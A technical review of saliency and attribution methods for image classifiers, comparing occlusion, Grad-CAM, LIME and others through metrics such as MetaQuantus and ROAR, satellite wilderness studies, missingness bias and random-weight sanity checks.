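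Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels. If two classes both score 0.9, one covering 9,000 pixels gets an average of 0.0001 per pixel and one covering 1,000 gets 0.0009. In a real tile, the values reached 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for the smaller urban area. The difference in brightness between the two maps therefore partly reflects the sizes of the two areas.

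DeepLIFT, the fifth method in the study, backpropagates the difference between the network's activations on the image and on a reference image. The user therefore has to choose a reference image, much as occlusion requires choosing what to fill the covered region with.

### Ten metrics

Klotz and colleagues evaluated the maps with ten metrics in five categories. They then evaluated the metrics themselves with MetaQuantus, a procedure that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). The last column gives each metric's average MetaQuantus score over the three datasets, where 1 is ideal.

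| Category | Metric | What it measures | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Estimate | Correlation between pixels' attributions and the fall in score when they are removed | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | Iterative Removal of Features (IROF) | How fast the score falls as segments are removed in ranked order | 0.60 |
| Robustness | Average Sensitivity | Average change in the map after slight noise | 0.68 |
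| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | Largest change in the map relative to the change in the image | 0.79 |
| Localisation | Top-K Intersection | Share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the labelled class | 0.51 |
| Localisation | Relevance Rank Accuracy | The same, with as many pixels as the class covers | 0.52 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | How unevenly the attributions are distributed | 0.57 |
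| Complexity | Complexity | Entropy of the attributions | 0.63 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) | How much more complex the map becomes when the network's weights are random | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | Similarity between the maps for two classes | 0.60 |

Several of these metrics are less reliable for classes that cover much of a tile. If forest fills a tile, every pixel lies on the labelled class, so any map gets a perfect Top-K Intersection score. Sparseness is higher for maps that concentrate on a few pixels. On one forest tile, an occlusion map that covered the forest evenly scored 0.08, while an LRP map that picked out a small part of it scored 0.47. The even map is arguably the better description, since the whole tile is forest. The faithfulness metrics remove pixels and rerun the model, so their scores, like occlusion maps, depend on what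 replaces the removed pixels.

### Testing the metrics with MetaQuantus

MetaQuantus needs no correct attribution map, because it tests only whether a metric behaves consistently:

1. Make maps with several methods and score them with the metric.
2. Add noise too slight to change the predicted label, then make and score new maps. The scores should keep a similar distribution, and the methods should keep their order on each image.
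3. Add enough noise to change the predicted label, and repeat. This time the distribution should change, and each original map should score higher than its disrupted counterpart.
4. Express each of these four results as a number from 0 to 1 and average them.

Klotz and colleagues did this on 512 images per dataset and averaged the results for noise in the image and noise in the network's parameters.

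The two localisation metrics scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than a metric that always returned the same number. Such a metric would score about 0.5, because it would pass both tests with slight noise and fail both tests with disruptive noise. Klotz and colleagues attribute the low scores to tiles with a single class, where the localisation metrics are constant.

The low scores for faithfulness are harder to interpret. On BigEarthNet, the original maps rarely scored higher than maps of the disrupted network, with results of 0.28 for Faithfulness Estimate and 0.01 for IROF. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to redundant features and off-distribution inputs. But step 3 assumes that a map of a disrupted network should score lower, which is questionable for faithfulness because an attribution method can describe a disrupted network as accurately as an intact one. In that case, a good faithfulness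 metric should not give the map a lower score.

IROF scored 1.0 on the other disruptive test. Klotz and colleagues take this to mean that the distribution of its scores stayed the same, but 1 is the ideal result, so it should mean that the distribution changed. Together with the 0.01, that would mean disruption generally raised IROF's scores.

Four versions of IROF were also tested on BigEarthNet. Removing the highest-ranked segments first gave a MetaQuantus score of 0.58 with a uniform random fill, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean value. Removing the lowest-ranked segments first, with the mean value, gave 0.75. Changing the order therefore raised the score more than changing the fill from black to the mean.

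In one farmland tile, for example, the score was 0.31 after removing the 90 per cent of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values, and 0.72 after removing the 90 per cent with the lowest.

### How the attribution methods ranked

The table shows each method's scores averaged over the three datasets, using the metric with the best MetaQuantus score in each category. Klotz and colleagues converted the scores so that higher is always better. The "Average" column is the unweighted mean of the five scores, and the times are for one DeepGlobe map.

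| Method | IROF | Local Lipschitz | Relevance Rank | Complexity | MPRT | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| LRP | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 2.04 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 28.63 |
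| Random map | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM also ranked first when Klotz and colleagues normalised the scores before averaging, and they recommend it as a general starting point. But its lead over DeepLIFT is narrow. Grad-CAM scored 0.85 for complexity on Five Billion Pixels, but only 0.47 and 0.42 on the other two datasets. If it had scored 0.45 on Five Billion Pixels, DeepLIFT would have the higher mean without normalisation.

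Occlusion scored highest on Faithfulness Estimate, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for a random map. The lead over Grad-CAM is small, and the metric is itself a form of occlusion. LRP ranks above occlusion in the table only because of the Local Lipschitz column.

Klotz and colleagues recommend the robustness and randomisation metrics as the most reliable, but random maps score well on some of them. The random map scored 0.85 on Average Sensitivity, which beat the average of every real method, and 0.97 on Random Logit, also the highest score. A fixed blob in the middle of every tile would get perfect robustness scores because it would never change. These metrics can expose an unstable method, but a good score doesn't show that a map matches the network. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that reliability does not imply validity, and call the results indicative.

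Their other recommendations follow from the problems with large classes and fills. They advise using faithfulness metrics cautiously, with the mean as the fill and the lowest-ranked features removed first. Localisation metrics need accurate outlines of each class, and complexity scores should be interpreted with class size in mind.

Klotz and colleagues compared methods at commonly used settings. They varied the fill in IROF but not in occlusion, so their ranking does not show how well occlusion would perform with a mean fill or another patch size.

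### The 2021 comparison

Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, compared ten methods on the satellite datasets BigEarthNet and SEN12MS. They judged occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. None of the three gave fine detail, and occlusion and LIME took a lot of computation.

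Both studies found that occlusion is slow but does well on some measures of quality, and both favour Grad-CAM. Their results differ most clearly on LIME, which Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos placed among their best three methods but which came last of five in the 2025 study.

Their agreement on occlusion is weaker support than two unrelated studies would give. Both used a version of BigEarthNet, and Klotz and colleagues cite the 2021 study as an example of filling with zero, so a weakness of filling with zero could affect both sets of results. *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification* (2022) also found occlusion the most reliable of eight methods, on radar images. That finding is based on occlusion being the least sensitive to small changes, which is again a measure of stability.

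### Using occlusion to study wilderness

Some researchers use explanations to learn about the land as well as the model. *JUNGLE-NET* (Stomberg, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes this goal as less common in remote sensing and applies it to the appearance of wilderness. For the follow-up, *Exploring Wilderness Characteristics Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery* (2022), Stomberg, Stone and colleagues trained a network to distinguish "wild" from "anthropogenic" land in Norway, Sweden and Finland.

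The wild tiles came from strict nature reserves, wilderness areas and national parks, and the anthropogenic ones from built-up and agricultural areas and their surroundings. Each of the 23,919 tiles was 2.56 kilometres wide and had ten bands. The researchers kept nearby tiles in the same subset so that the test tiles would not be neighbours of the training tiles. The network classified 2,398 of the 2,404 test tiles correctly.

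Their method, activation space occlusion sensitivity, covers values inside the network instead of pixels in the image:

1. A U-Net converts the image into an activation map of the same width and height. Each pixel now has three values between −1 and 1.
2. A small classifier receives only this map and gives a score from 0 (anthropogenic) to 1 (wild).
3. Treat each pixel's three values as a position in a cube. Pixels close together in the cube are similar to the network, wherever they are on the ground.
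4. Choose a small cube, 0.1 wide. In every correctly classified training image, set the pixels that fall inside it to zero and rerun the classifier.
5. Divide the fall in score by the number of pixels altered and average over the images. The result is the sensitivity of that kind of pixel, positive for wild and negative for anthropogenic.
6. Repeat for every small cube that contains enough pixels.
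7. To map a new image, run the U-Net once and look up the sensitivity of each pixel.

Unlike a square patch, which covers a single place, this method covers everything of one kind at once, whatever its shape or location. For example, it can cover six similar clearings together. This partly avoids the problem that covering one clearing may have little effect on the classification while the others remain visible. The resulting maps follow lakes and fields almost pixel by pixel, and their values are comparable between images.

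The maps also take little computation once the sensitivities are known. By comparison, Stomberg and colleagues made ordinary occlusion maps with an 8-pixel square and a stride of 4, which takes 3,969 model runs per tile.

During training, activations were randomly set to zero so that the classifier would learn to treat zero as a neutral fill. Strips from one image were also pasted into another, and the label was adjusted in proportion to the area, which taught the network to give intermediate scores and so to respond to small changes. Because the test removes all pixels of one kind rather than a random selection, some altered maps may still be unlike those used in training.

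The method also has drawbacks. It requires a network built for the purpose, and each pixel's value is an average over the training images, not a measurement of its effect in the displayed image. After the researchers remove something, other activations may still carry traces of it, because the U-Net has already mixed information from neighbouring pixels. The same may be true of the road users that Guo and colleagues deleted inside a driving model.

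Redundancy can also remain a problem. One strongly wild kind of pixel had a sensitivity of 0.0000018. At that sensitivity, all 65,536 pixels in a tile would add up to only 0.12, but the network usually scores a wild tile close to 1.

Stomberg and colleagues also tried the method on photographs, training networks to tell dining rooms from bedrooms and windmills from lighthouses. The maps for the photographs were mostly neutral and often highlighted edges, while the satellite maps highlighted whole areas and had little neutral area. This supports the claim that evidence is more spread out in satellite images, though the comparison covers only two pairs of photographic classes.

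### From the network to the landscape

The wilderness maps marked wetlands as wild, and villages, farmland and felled forest as anthropogenic. Lakes were neutral, and the network did not distinguish a reservoir from a natural lake. Large, uniform areas tended to count as wild, and narrow strips near edges as anthropogenic.

These findings about the network are evidence about nature only if the network's cues reflect ecological differences and not just how the researchers chose the tiles. Wetland made up 14.6 per cent of the wild class but 1.1 per cent of the anthropogenic class. For open ground with little vegetation, the figures were 16.9 and 0.3 per cent. A network could therefore score well by learning which landscapes governments tend to protect, without learning how human activity changes a given landscape.

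An error in Finland suggests this danger is real. The network treated industrial peat extraction fields as wild. Stomberg and colleagues think the training data contained few or no such fields. The fields may have looked similar to natural wetland, which nearly always had the label "wild". Stomberg and colleagues claim that an interpretable model lets them rule out Clever Hans effects, but this error makes that claim hard to accept.

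The case for forest loss is stronger because it has been checked independently. Around Alvdal in Norway, the anthropogenic area on the map grew considerably between 2017 and 2020, and a separate global map of tree cover shows substantial forest loss there in the same period. Together, the maps are good evidence that the network responds to felling, at least in this valley.

The claim about roads has no such check. The maps sometimes highlighted the land beside a road but not the road, and did not highlight power lines. Stomberg and colleagues infer that some roads strongly affect the nearby vegetation, perhaps through pollution or de-icing salt. That is possible, but the U-Net may also have spread the road's signal into neighbouring pixels.

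Researchers could first test the network by replacing the road with forest while keeping the verges, then replacing the verges with forest while keeping the road. If the verges were responsible for the network's output, botanists could survey plants beside highlighted and unhighlighted roads, without knowing which were which, and any difference in the plants would be evidence about nature. For wetlands, a fair test would compare protected and unprotected sites of the same type, latitude and altitude.

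### Research and operational use

These optical studies use attribution maps only for research. Stomberg and colleagues say their method has the potential to monitor conservation, but they mapped only selected sites. Klotz and colleagues mention maritime surveillance, and using attribution maps as rough training labels for tree species, as possible applications, but report no agency that relies on the maps for either. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos worked with benchmark datasets. The Sentinel-2 satellites supply images continuously, so a monitoring service would have the data it needs, but it would still have to show that its maps stay accurate in landscapes missing from the training set.

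## What a model does with a blanked-out region

When an investigator covers a patch and the score falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding to how unusual the altered image looks. A single run measures only the combined effect. Researchers have tried to measure the second effect separately and have proposed several ways to reduce it.

### Two causes in one number

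Imagine every ordinary photograph that matches image *x* everywhere outside patch *p*, and let *m* be the model's average score over all of them. The attribution from the occlusion formula then splits into two parts:

*R*(*p*) = [*f*(*x*) − *m*] + [*m* − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced by a fill)].

Covering a patch changes the score in two ways: the network loses the information in the patch, and it responds to the fill. Suppose covering a dog's head lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.35, and let *m* be the score after the loss of information alone. If *m* is 0.40, lost information accounts for 0.50 of the drop and the fill for 0.05. If *m* is 0.85, lost information accounts for 0.05 and the fill for 0.50. The occlusion map shows the same total drop of 0.55 in both cases. The fill can also raise the score, as it probably did when a black rectangle on farmland increased the score for "agricultural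 land".

Calculating *m* exactly would require all those photographs, which nobody has. A control patch is an easy partial check. If covering any piece of sky or wall lowers the score by about 0.2, a fall of 0.25 over the dog's head is weak evidence that the head matters. The control is imperfect because the disruption may depend on where the patch lies and what surrounds it.

High accuracy on ordinary photographs does little to limit how a network responds to altered ones. Someone can even build a model to mislead explanations of this type, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed for gradient methods.

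### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a fill is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains new networks on the altered images:

1. Train a network and make an attribution map for every training and test image.
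2. In each image, replace a set share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.
5. Train five networks in this way for each attribution method and each share of pixels, and average their accuracy.

The most informative result came from a control that replaced randomly chosen pixels. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68 per cent on whole images to 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images, although the original network could not use it.

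This is strong evidence that accuracy can fall sharply without a large loss of information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise found that both causes contribute to the drop in accuracy in a deletion test. But scattering the fill over 90 per cent of an image disrupts it much more than placing one grey square over 2 per cent of it, so Hooker and colleagues' figures do not measure how much of an ordinary occlusion map comes from the fill.

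The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both start from the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Order of removal | 50% of pixels removed | 90% of pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 70.97 | 66.75 |
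| Integrated Gradients | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. When the model was not retrained, all three had seemed to work, because removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy quickly. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion or any other perturbation-based method.

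### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they make the maps with one network and evaluate them with others. This matters most when a network relies on a shortcut, like the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. A faithful map would rank the tag first, so ROAR would remove it from every training image, and a new network could learn to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy would barely fall, and the faithful map would score poorly. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR indicates which features are important in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses.

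Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. They suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant pixels are gone. This would reveal redundancy in the data, but not which redundant cues the original network used.

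Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same difficulty. They generated examples with 16 features, all of which contained a shared source of noise and four of which also contained the signal that determined the label. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contained no signal. The accuracy of a fixed linear model soon fell, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score.

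But a linear model fitted to these data also uses the other 12 features. They contain the noise without the signal, so subtracting them cancels some of the noise in the four informative features. Removing them therefore damages the fixed model, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. In this example, retraining correctly identifies where the information is but gives the wrong answer about which features the original model relied on.

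*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the network retrained in ROAR can also use the positions of the missing pixels, a cue that wasn't in the original photographs. If a map ranks a bird's outline highest, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped trace in the fill colour, which the network can learn to use. This may partly explain why edge-like maps did worse than random removal, although Hooker and colleagues' results do not establish that.

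### Smooth maps and random rectangles

An early experiment on small images suggested that the smoothness of a map affects its ROAR score. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not fall for three methods, including Integrated Gradients, until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. When the researchers smoothed the maps of their own method, its results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

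In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which averages each value with its neighbours and uses neither the image nor the network. The smoothed maps scored better on ROAR than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that such a filter cannot add information about the network to a map.

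They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR grade while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. Half the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and an accurate map gives the top rank to the pixel its model relies on. Removing the top-ranked pixel then leaves the label readable in half the cases. If every map instead ranks the first pixel highest, removal always destroys the label, so the grade improves even though the maps no longer distinguish between the models.

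The smoothing experiment is less decisive than the proof. A filter that adds no information can still make a noisy ranking more accurate, just as averaging several poor measurements gives a better one. Some of the improvement in those 76 comparisons may therefore reflect more accurate rankings.

Random removal avoids this problem because a random map contains no information about the model. On photographs of 200 bird species, networks retrained after the random removal of 90 per cent of the pixels were 61.95 per cent accurate. When Song and colleagues removed the same area as one random rectangle, accuracy was 5.33 per cent. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle removes most of those neighbours too. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' images, so the shape of the removed regions may explain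 part of these methods' large lead. Randomly placed regions of the same shape would have been a better control than random pixels.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of their datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 networks in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, which was too much computation to do on ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10.

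### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined what networks predict when part of an image is missing. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an investigator can delete a patch's token without replacing it. This isn't possible with a convolutional network, which needs a value at every position.

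For the main comparison, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches.

Removing half of each image at random shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a black-and-white pattern of squares resembles. ViT-S's predictions stayed about as evenly spread over the classes as before. In a separate example, Jain and colleagues covered a smaller part of a flatworm photograph, and ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black.

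Jain and colleagues also removed the least important patches first, using a gradient map to estimate importance roughly. ResNet-50's label still changed quickly. This is better evidence of bias than the random removals, because removing patches that are mostly background is less likely to change the label through lost information. They then measured how closely each new label was related in meaning to the original. With a quarter of the image removed, ResNet-50's new labels were largely irrelevant to the picture, while ViT-S's remained related to it.

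The comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separated the two by also testing ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the vision transformer itself.

ResNet-50's bias was about the same whether the missing region was filled with black, the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. The bias also appeared with superpixels and with larger patches, although it was weaker for very large ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further examples in which ResNet-50 gave masked images plausible but wrong labels, while transformers with dropped tokens labelled them correctly.

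### What the bias does to LIME

LIME covers many regions at once, so missingness bias should affect it more than occlusion with a single moving square. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same images with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would, so changing the fill from black to yellow could produce an almost unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

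Jain and colleagues also removed the patches that each map ranked highest and counted how often the label changed. On ResNet-50, the label changed about equally often whether they used the model's own maps, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of ViT-S, or random maps. On ViT-S, using the model's own maps changed the label most often. They conclude that the bias makes the explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

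The test used to grade the maps also blacks out patches, so this result has two possible causes. The maps may be poor, or the test may not distinguish good maps from poor ones because black patches change the label wherever they fall. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that bias during evaluation outweighs the importance of the removed regions. The comparison of fill colours is better evidence against the maps because it doesn't rely on such a test.

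### Repairs

A blurred patch has softer edges than a black one and keeps roughly the right colours. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced ResNet-50's bias without removing it. But blur leaves information behind, and they could still roughly tell the label by eye when the whole image was blurred. If a network can recognise a sheep from a white smear on a green one, blurring the sheep will lower the class score too little.

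*Generated fill.* A generative model can fill the region with realistic content, which keeps the image closer to the training data. In effect, this estimates *m* by sampling what could plausibly be behind the patch. But the generator adds assumptions about what belongs there. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. When the investigator covers the snow, the generator paints more snow, and the score hardly changes. When the investigator covers the dog, the generator paints snow there too, which adds to the evidence for "husky". The map would therefore assign the snow almost no importance, although the classifier depends on it entirely.

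A better generator makes this problem worse, because it learns the link between huskies and snow more accurately and restores the shortcut more reliably. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one scattered and one more structured, from which a generator reconstructed images with the same content. The corresponding attribution maps got the same deletion score because the generator had restored what was deleted.

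A generator can be useful when the investigator wants a specific comparison. *GANMEX* generates fills for explaining why a network chose one class over another. Occlusion with these fills did best overall when the researchers graded the maps with ROAR. But ROAR has the weaknesses described above, and someone must still train the generator and check its fills.

Averaging the results over several fills makes them depend less on any one colour. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) lists Expected Gradients among the many successors to Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients averages over reference images drawn from the data. For occlusion, using ten fills at each of 169 positions takes 1,690 runs instead of 169. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the fills share. If each of ten colours disrupts the network enough to lower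 the score by 0.2, the average drop still includes that 0.2. The fills may also be less varied than they appear, as with the radar fills that mostly resembled land.

Dropping tokens, like attention masking, needs no fill but works only on transformers whose internals the investigator can access. An engineer whose product uses a convolutional network could apply it to a transformer instead, but that would not explain the product's network. The regions must also follow the token grid. Jain and colleagues had to drop a whole token whenever a superpixel touched any part of it, so they removed slightly more than they intended.

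Dropping tokens might also produce off-distribution inputs if a network was trained only on complete images. Jain and colleagues checked this by training another ViT-S with half the tokens dropped at random. This model behaved much like the original when they removed parts of an image, which suggests that the original could already handle missing tokens.

Training ResNet-50 the same way, with half the patches blacked out, made a large difference. The model then kept its original label far longer as patches disappeared, and its LIME maps did better than random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

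This differs from ROAR because the masks are random, so their shape cannot reveal the label, and one trained network is enough to test any number of maps. That network is still different from the one trained on whole images. Developers can avoid this problem by training with masks before release and deploying that version, so that the model they explain is the one they use. They must make sure that the masks are unrelated to the labels, unlike the gaps in Li and colleagues' braking study.

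### Scoring the fill

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes a way to compare fills, the R-OMS score. Schlegel and Hänsch describe this score as the model's confidence in the reference class when it receives the occluded image. An off-distribution fill tends to lower that confidence more than a plausible one does. Bluecher and colleagues used the score on different models to compare several fills and ways of dividing the image.

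Suppose an investigator covers the same third of a dog photograph first with grey and then with generated content. The "dog" score is 0.3 with the grey and 0.7 with the generated fill, so R-OMS would rate the generated fill as more reliable. That is correct if the grey itself disrupted the network. But if the generator painted some fur back in, the higher score reflects evidence that the investigator meant to remove. A fill that restored the original pixels would be rated best, yet it would produce a blank map. R-OMS is therefore useful for detecting disruptive fills, but choosing between fills also requires measuring how much evidence each one removes.

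### The fill decides which method wins

Picard and colleagues measured both properties after finding that the choice of fill can change the result of a deletion test. They graded more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, repeating the test with different fills. They used 11 fills across their experiments, including zero, the dataset's mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequency components. The methods' ranking changed so much from fill to fill that they call the deletion test unreliable for comparing methods. The results for a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 maps, were just as unstable.

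The choice of fill can change how pixels rank even when a model handles unfamiliar inputs well. Take a linear model whose score is 2*a* + *b*, with pixel values *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8. Replacing *a* with zero lowers the score by 1.0, and replacing *b* with zero lowers it by 0.8, so *a* ranks first. With a fill of 0.5, the drops are 0 and 0.3, so *b* ranks first. Each ranking is correct for its own fill. For any linear model, no other ranking beats the occlusion map's in a deletion test that uses the same fill.

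Picard and colleagues prove that occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are all optimal when the test uses a zero fill. They also claim that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. This appears to be a sign error. Such noise raises pixel values by 0.5 on average, which would raise the score above by 1.0 for *a* and by 0.5 for *b*. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so it would be better to alter *b* first, the reverse of the gradient's order. The error does not affect the main conclusion, since two constant fills are enough to reverse a ranking.

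The insertion test gave a much more stable ranking on the ResNet50, over 14,000 maps, but Picard and colleagues don't count this in its favour. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and they found that the steps supplying 80 per cent of the insertion score mostly used off-distribution images, while the corresponding deletion steps mostly used images close to the training data. They argue that insertion rewards maps that bring the network back to familiar images quickly, whatever the fill. The ranking may therefore be stable because every version of the test has this same fault.

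Bluecher and colleagues suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce the dependence on the fill. Pihlgren and Främling graded their 300 combinations with a test of this kind. Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 10 fills and 12 methods, and found that its ranking of the methods also changed with the fill. They suggest that the score had looked stable earlier because Bluecher and colleagues tested it mainly with fills that remove little information.

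These results make narrow leads hard to interpret. Myana and colleagues, for example, report that their new method leads by an average of only 0.44 per cent on three tests of this type, and they reasonably describe it as comparable to the best existing methods. Changing the fill could easily alter a gap that small.

### A separate fill for each model

Picard and colleagues estimated how much information each fill removed by measuring how far it lowered the network's raw class scores. They measured how strange each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The network often predicted some class with high confidence even when the image was made only of fill, so a blank image was not neutral.

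Their remedy is to compute a fill for each network:

1. Start with an image whose mix of fine and coarse detail matches the average of the training photographs.
2. Run it through the network up to the layer before the class scores.
3. Adjust the positions of the detail to bring that layer's output closer to zero, and repeat.
4. Use the finished image as the source of replacement pixels in every photograph.

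When that layer outputs zero, the class scores come only from constants in the final layer, not from the picture. The fill differs between networks but is the same for every photograph, so it cannot restore the snow around a husky as a generated fill can. In the paper's measurements, it balanced removing information and avoiding strange images better than existing fills did.

The remedy also has drawbacks. It needs access to the network's internals, and Picard and colleagues note that the optimisation may not find the best image. An image that is neutral as a whole may stop being neutral when a piece of it appears in the middle of a lawn, with a visible border. Their measure of information removed also doesn't resolve the ambiguity it was meant to, because class scores can fall either when evidence is missing or when the image is strange. Finally, a better balance does not show that the new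 fill ranks attribution methods correctly. Testing that would require a model whose cues are already known, such as one with a planted shortcut.

### When the fall in score is the answer

The objection applies to conclusions about what the network used in the original photograph, but not to measurements of what happens when something covers a region. In such measurements, the whole fall in score counts, including any part caused by the network's response to a strange image.

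Mud, a wet leaf or a sticker can block a real camera's lens. If a steering network turns sharply when a dark patch covers the lower left of the image, the engineer has found a fault, whether the cause was a hidden lane line or the patch itself. Similarly, ResNet-50 classified Jain and colleagues' partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle. This error reveals little about how ResNet-50 recognises flatworms, but it is useful evidence of how the network handles obstructions. A network retrained with masks would handle them better, so testing it in place of the deployed one would hide the problem.

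When an engineer wants to know how a real obstruction would affect a steering model, the fill needs to resemble that obstruction. Mud on a lens is brown, blurred at the edges and in the same place in every frame, so a sharp grey square on a single frame is a poor substitute. The engineer would do better to film through a dirty lens, or at least to paste a realistic smear over a whole sequence, and measure how the steering changes.

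## Tests in which the right answer is known

When an attribution map highlights the dog in a photograph, the network may be using the dog, or the method may tend to highlight any large object with a clear outline. The map looks the same either way, and on an ordinary network nobody knows the true attribution. Researchers have therefore built cases in which they know part of the answer beforehand, by scrambling a network's weights, restricting which parts of the image can affect its output, or training it to use a shortcut. Others have proved that some kinds of attribution cannot be used to answer certain questions.

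| Test | What the researchers know beforehand | Perturbation methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The scrambled network has learned nothing | None in the original study |
| Image grids | Which cell can affect the class score | Occlusion and RISE |
| Planted shortcuts | Which cue the network relies on | None |
| Impossibility theorems | How the constructed models behave | SHAP |

### Random weights

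A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method draws the same map for it as for a trained network, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random values in 17 stages, from the class scores down to the first layer, and compared the new maps with the originals after each stage. In another version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

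| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Kept the object's shape, but the signs no longer matched |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it fails as guided backpropagation does. For the methods in the last row, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when computed on absolute values. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out this mismatch, since a person comparing the pictures could miss a change that shows up in some of the measures.

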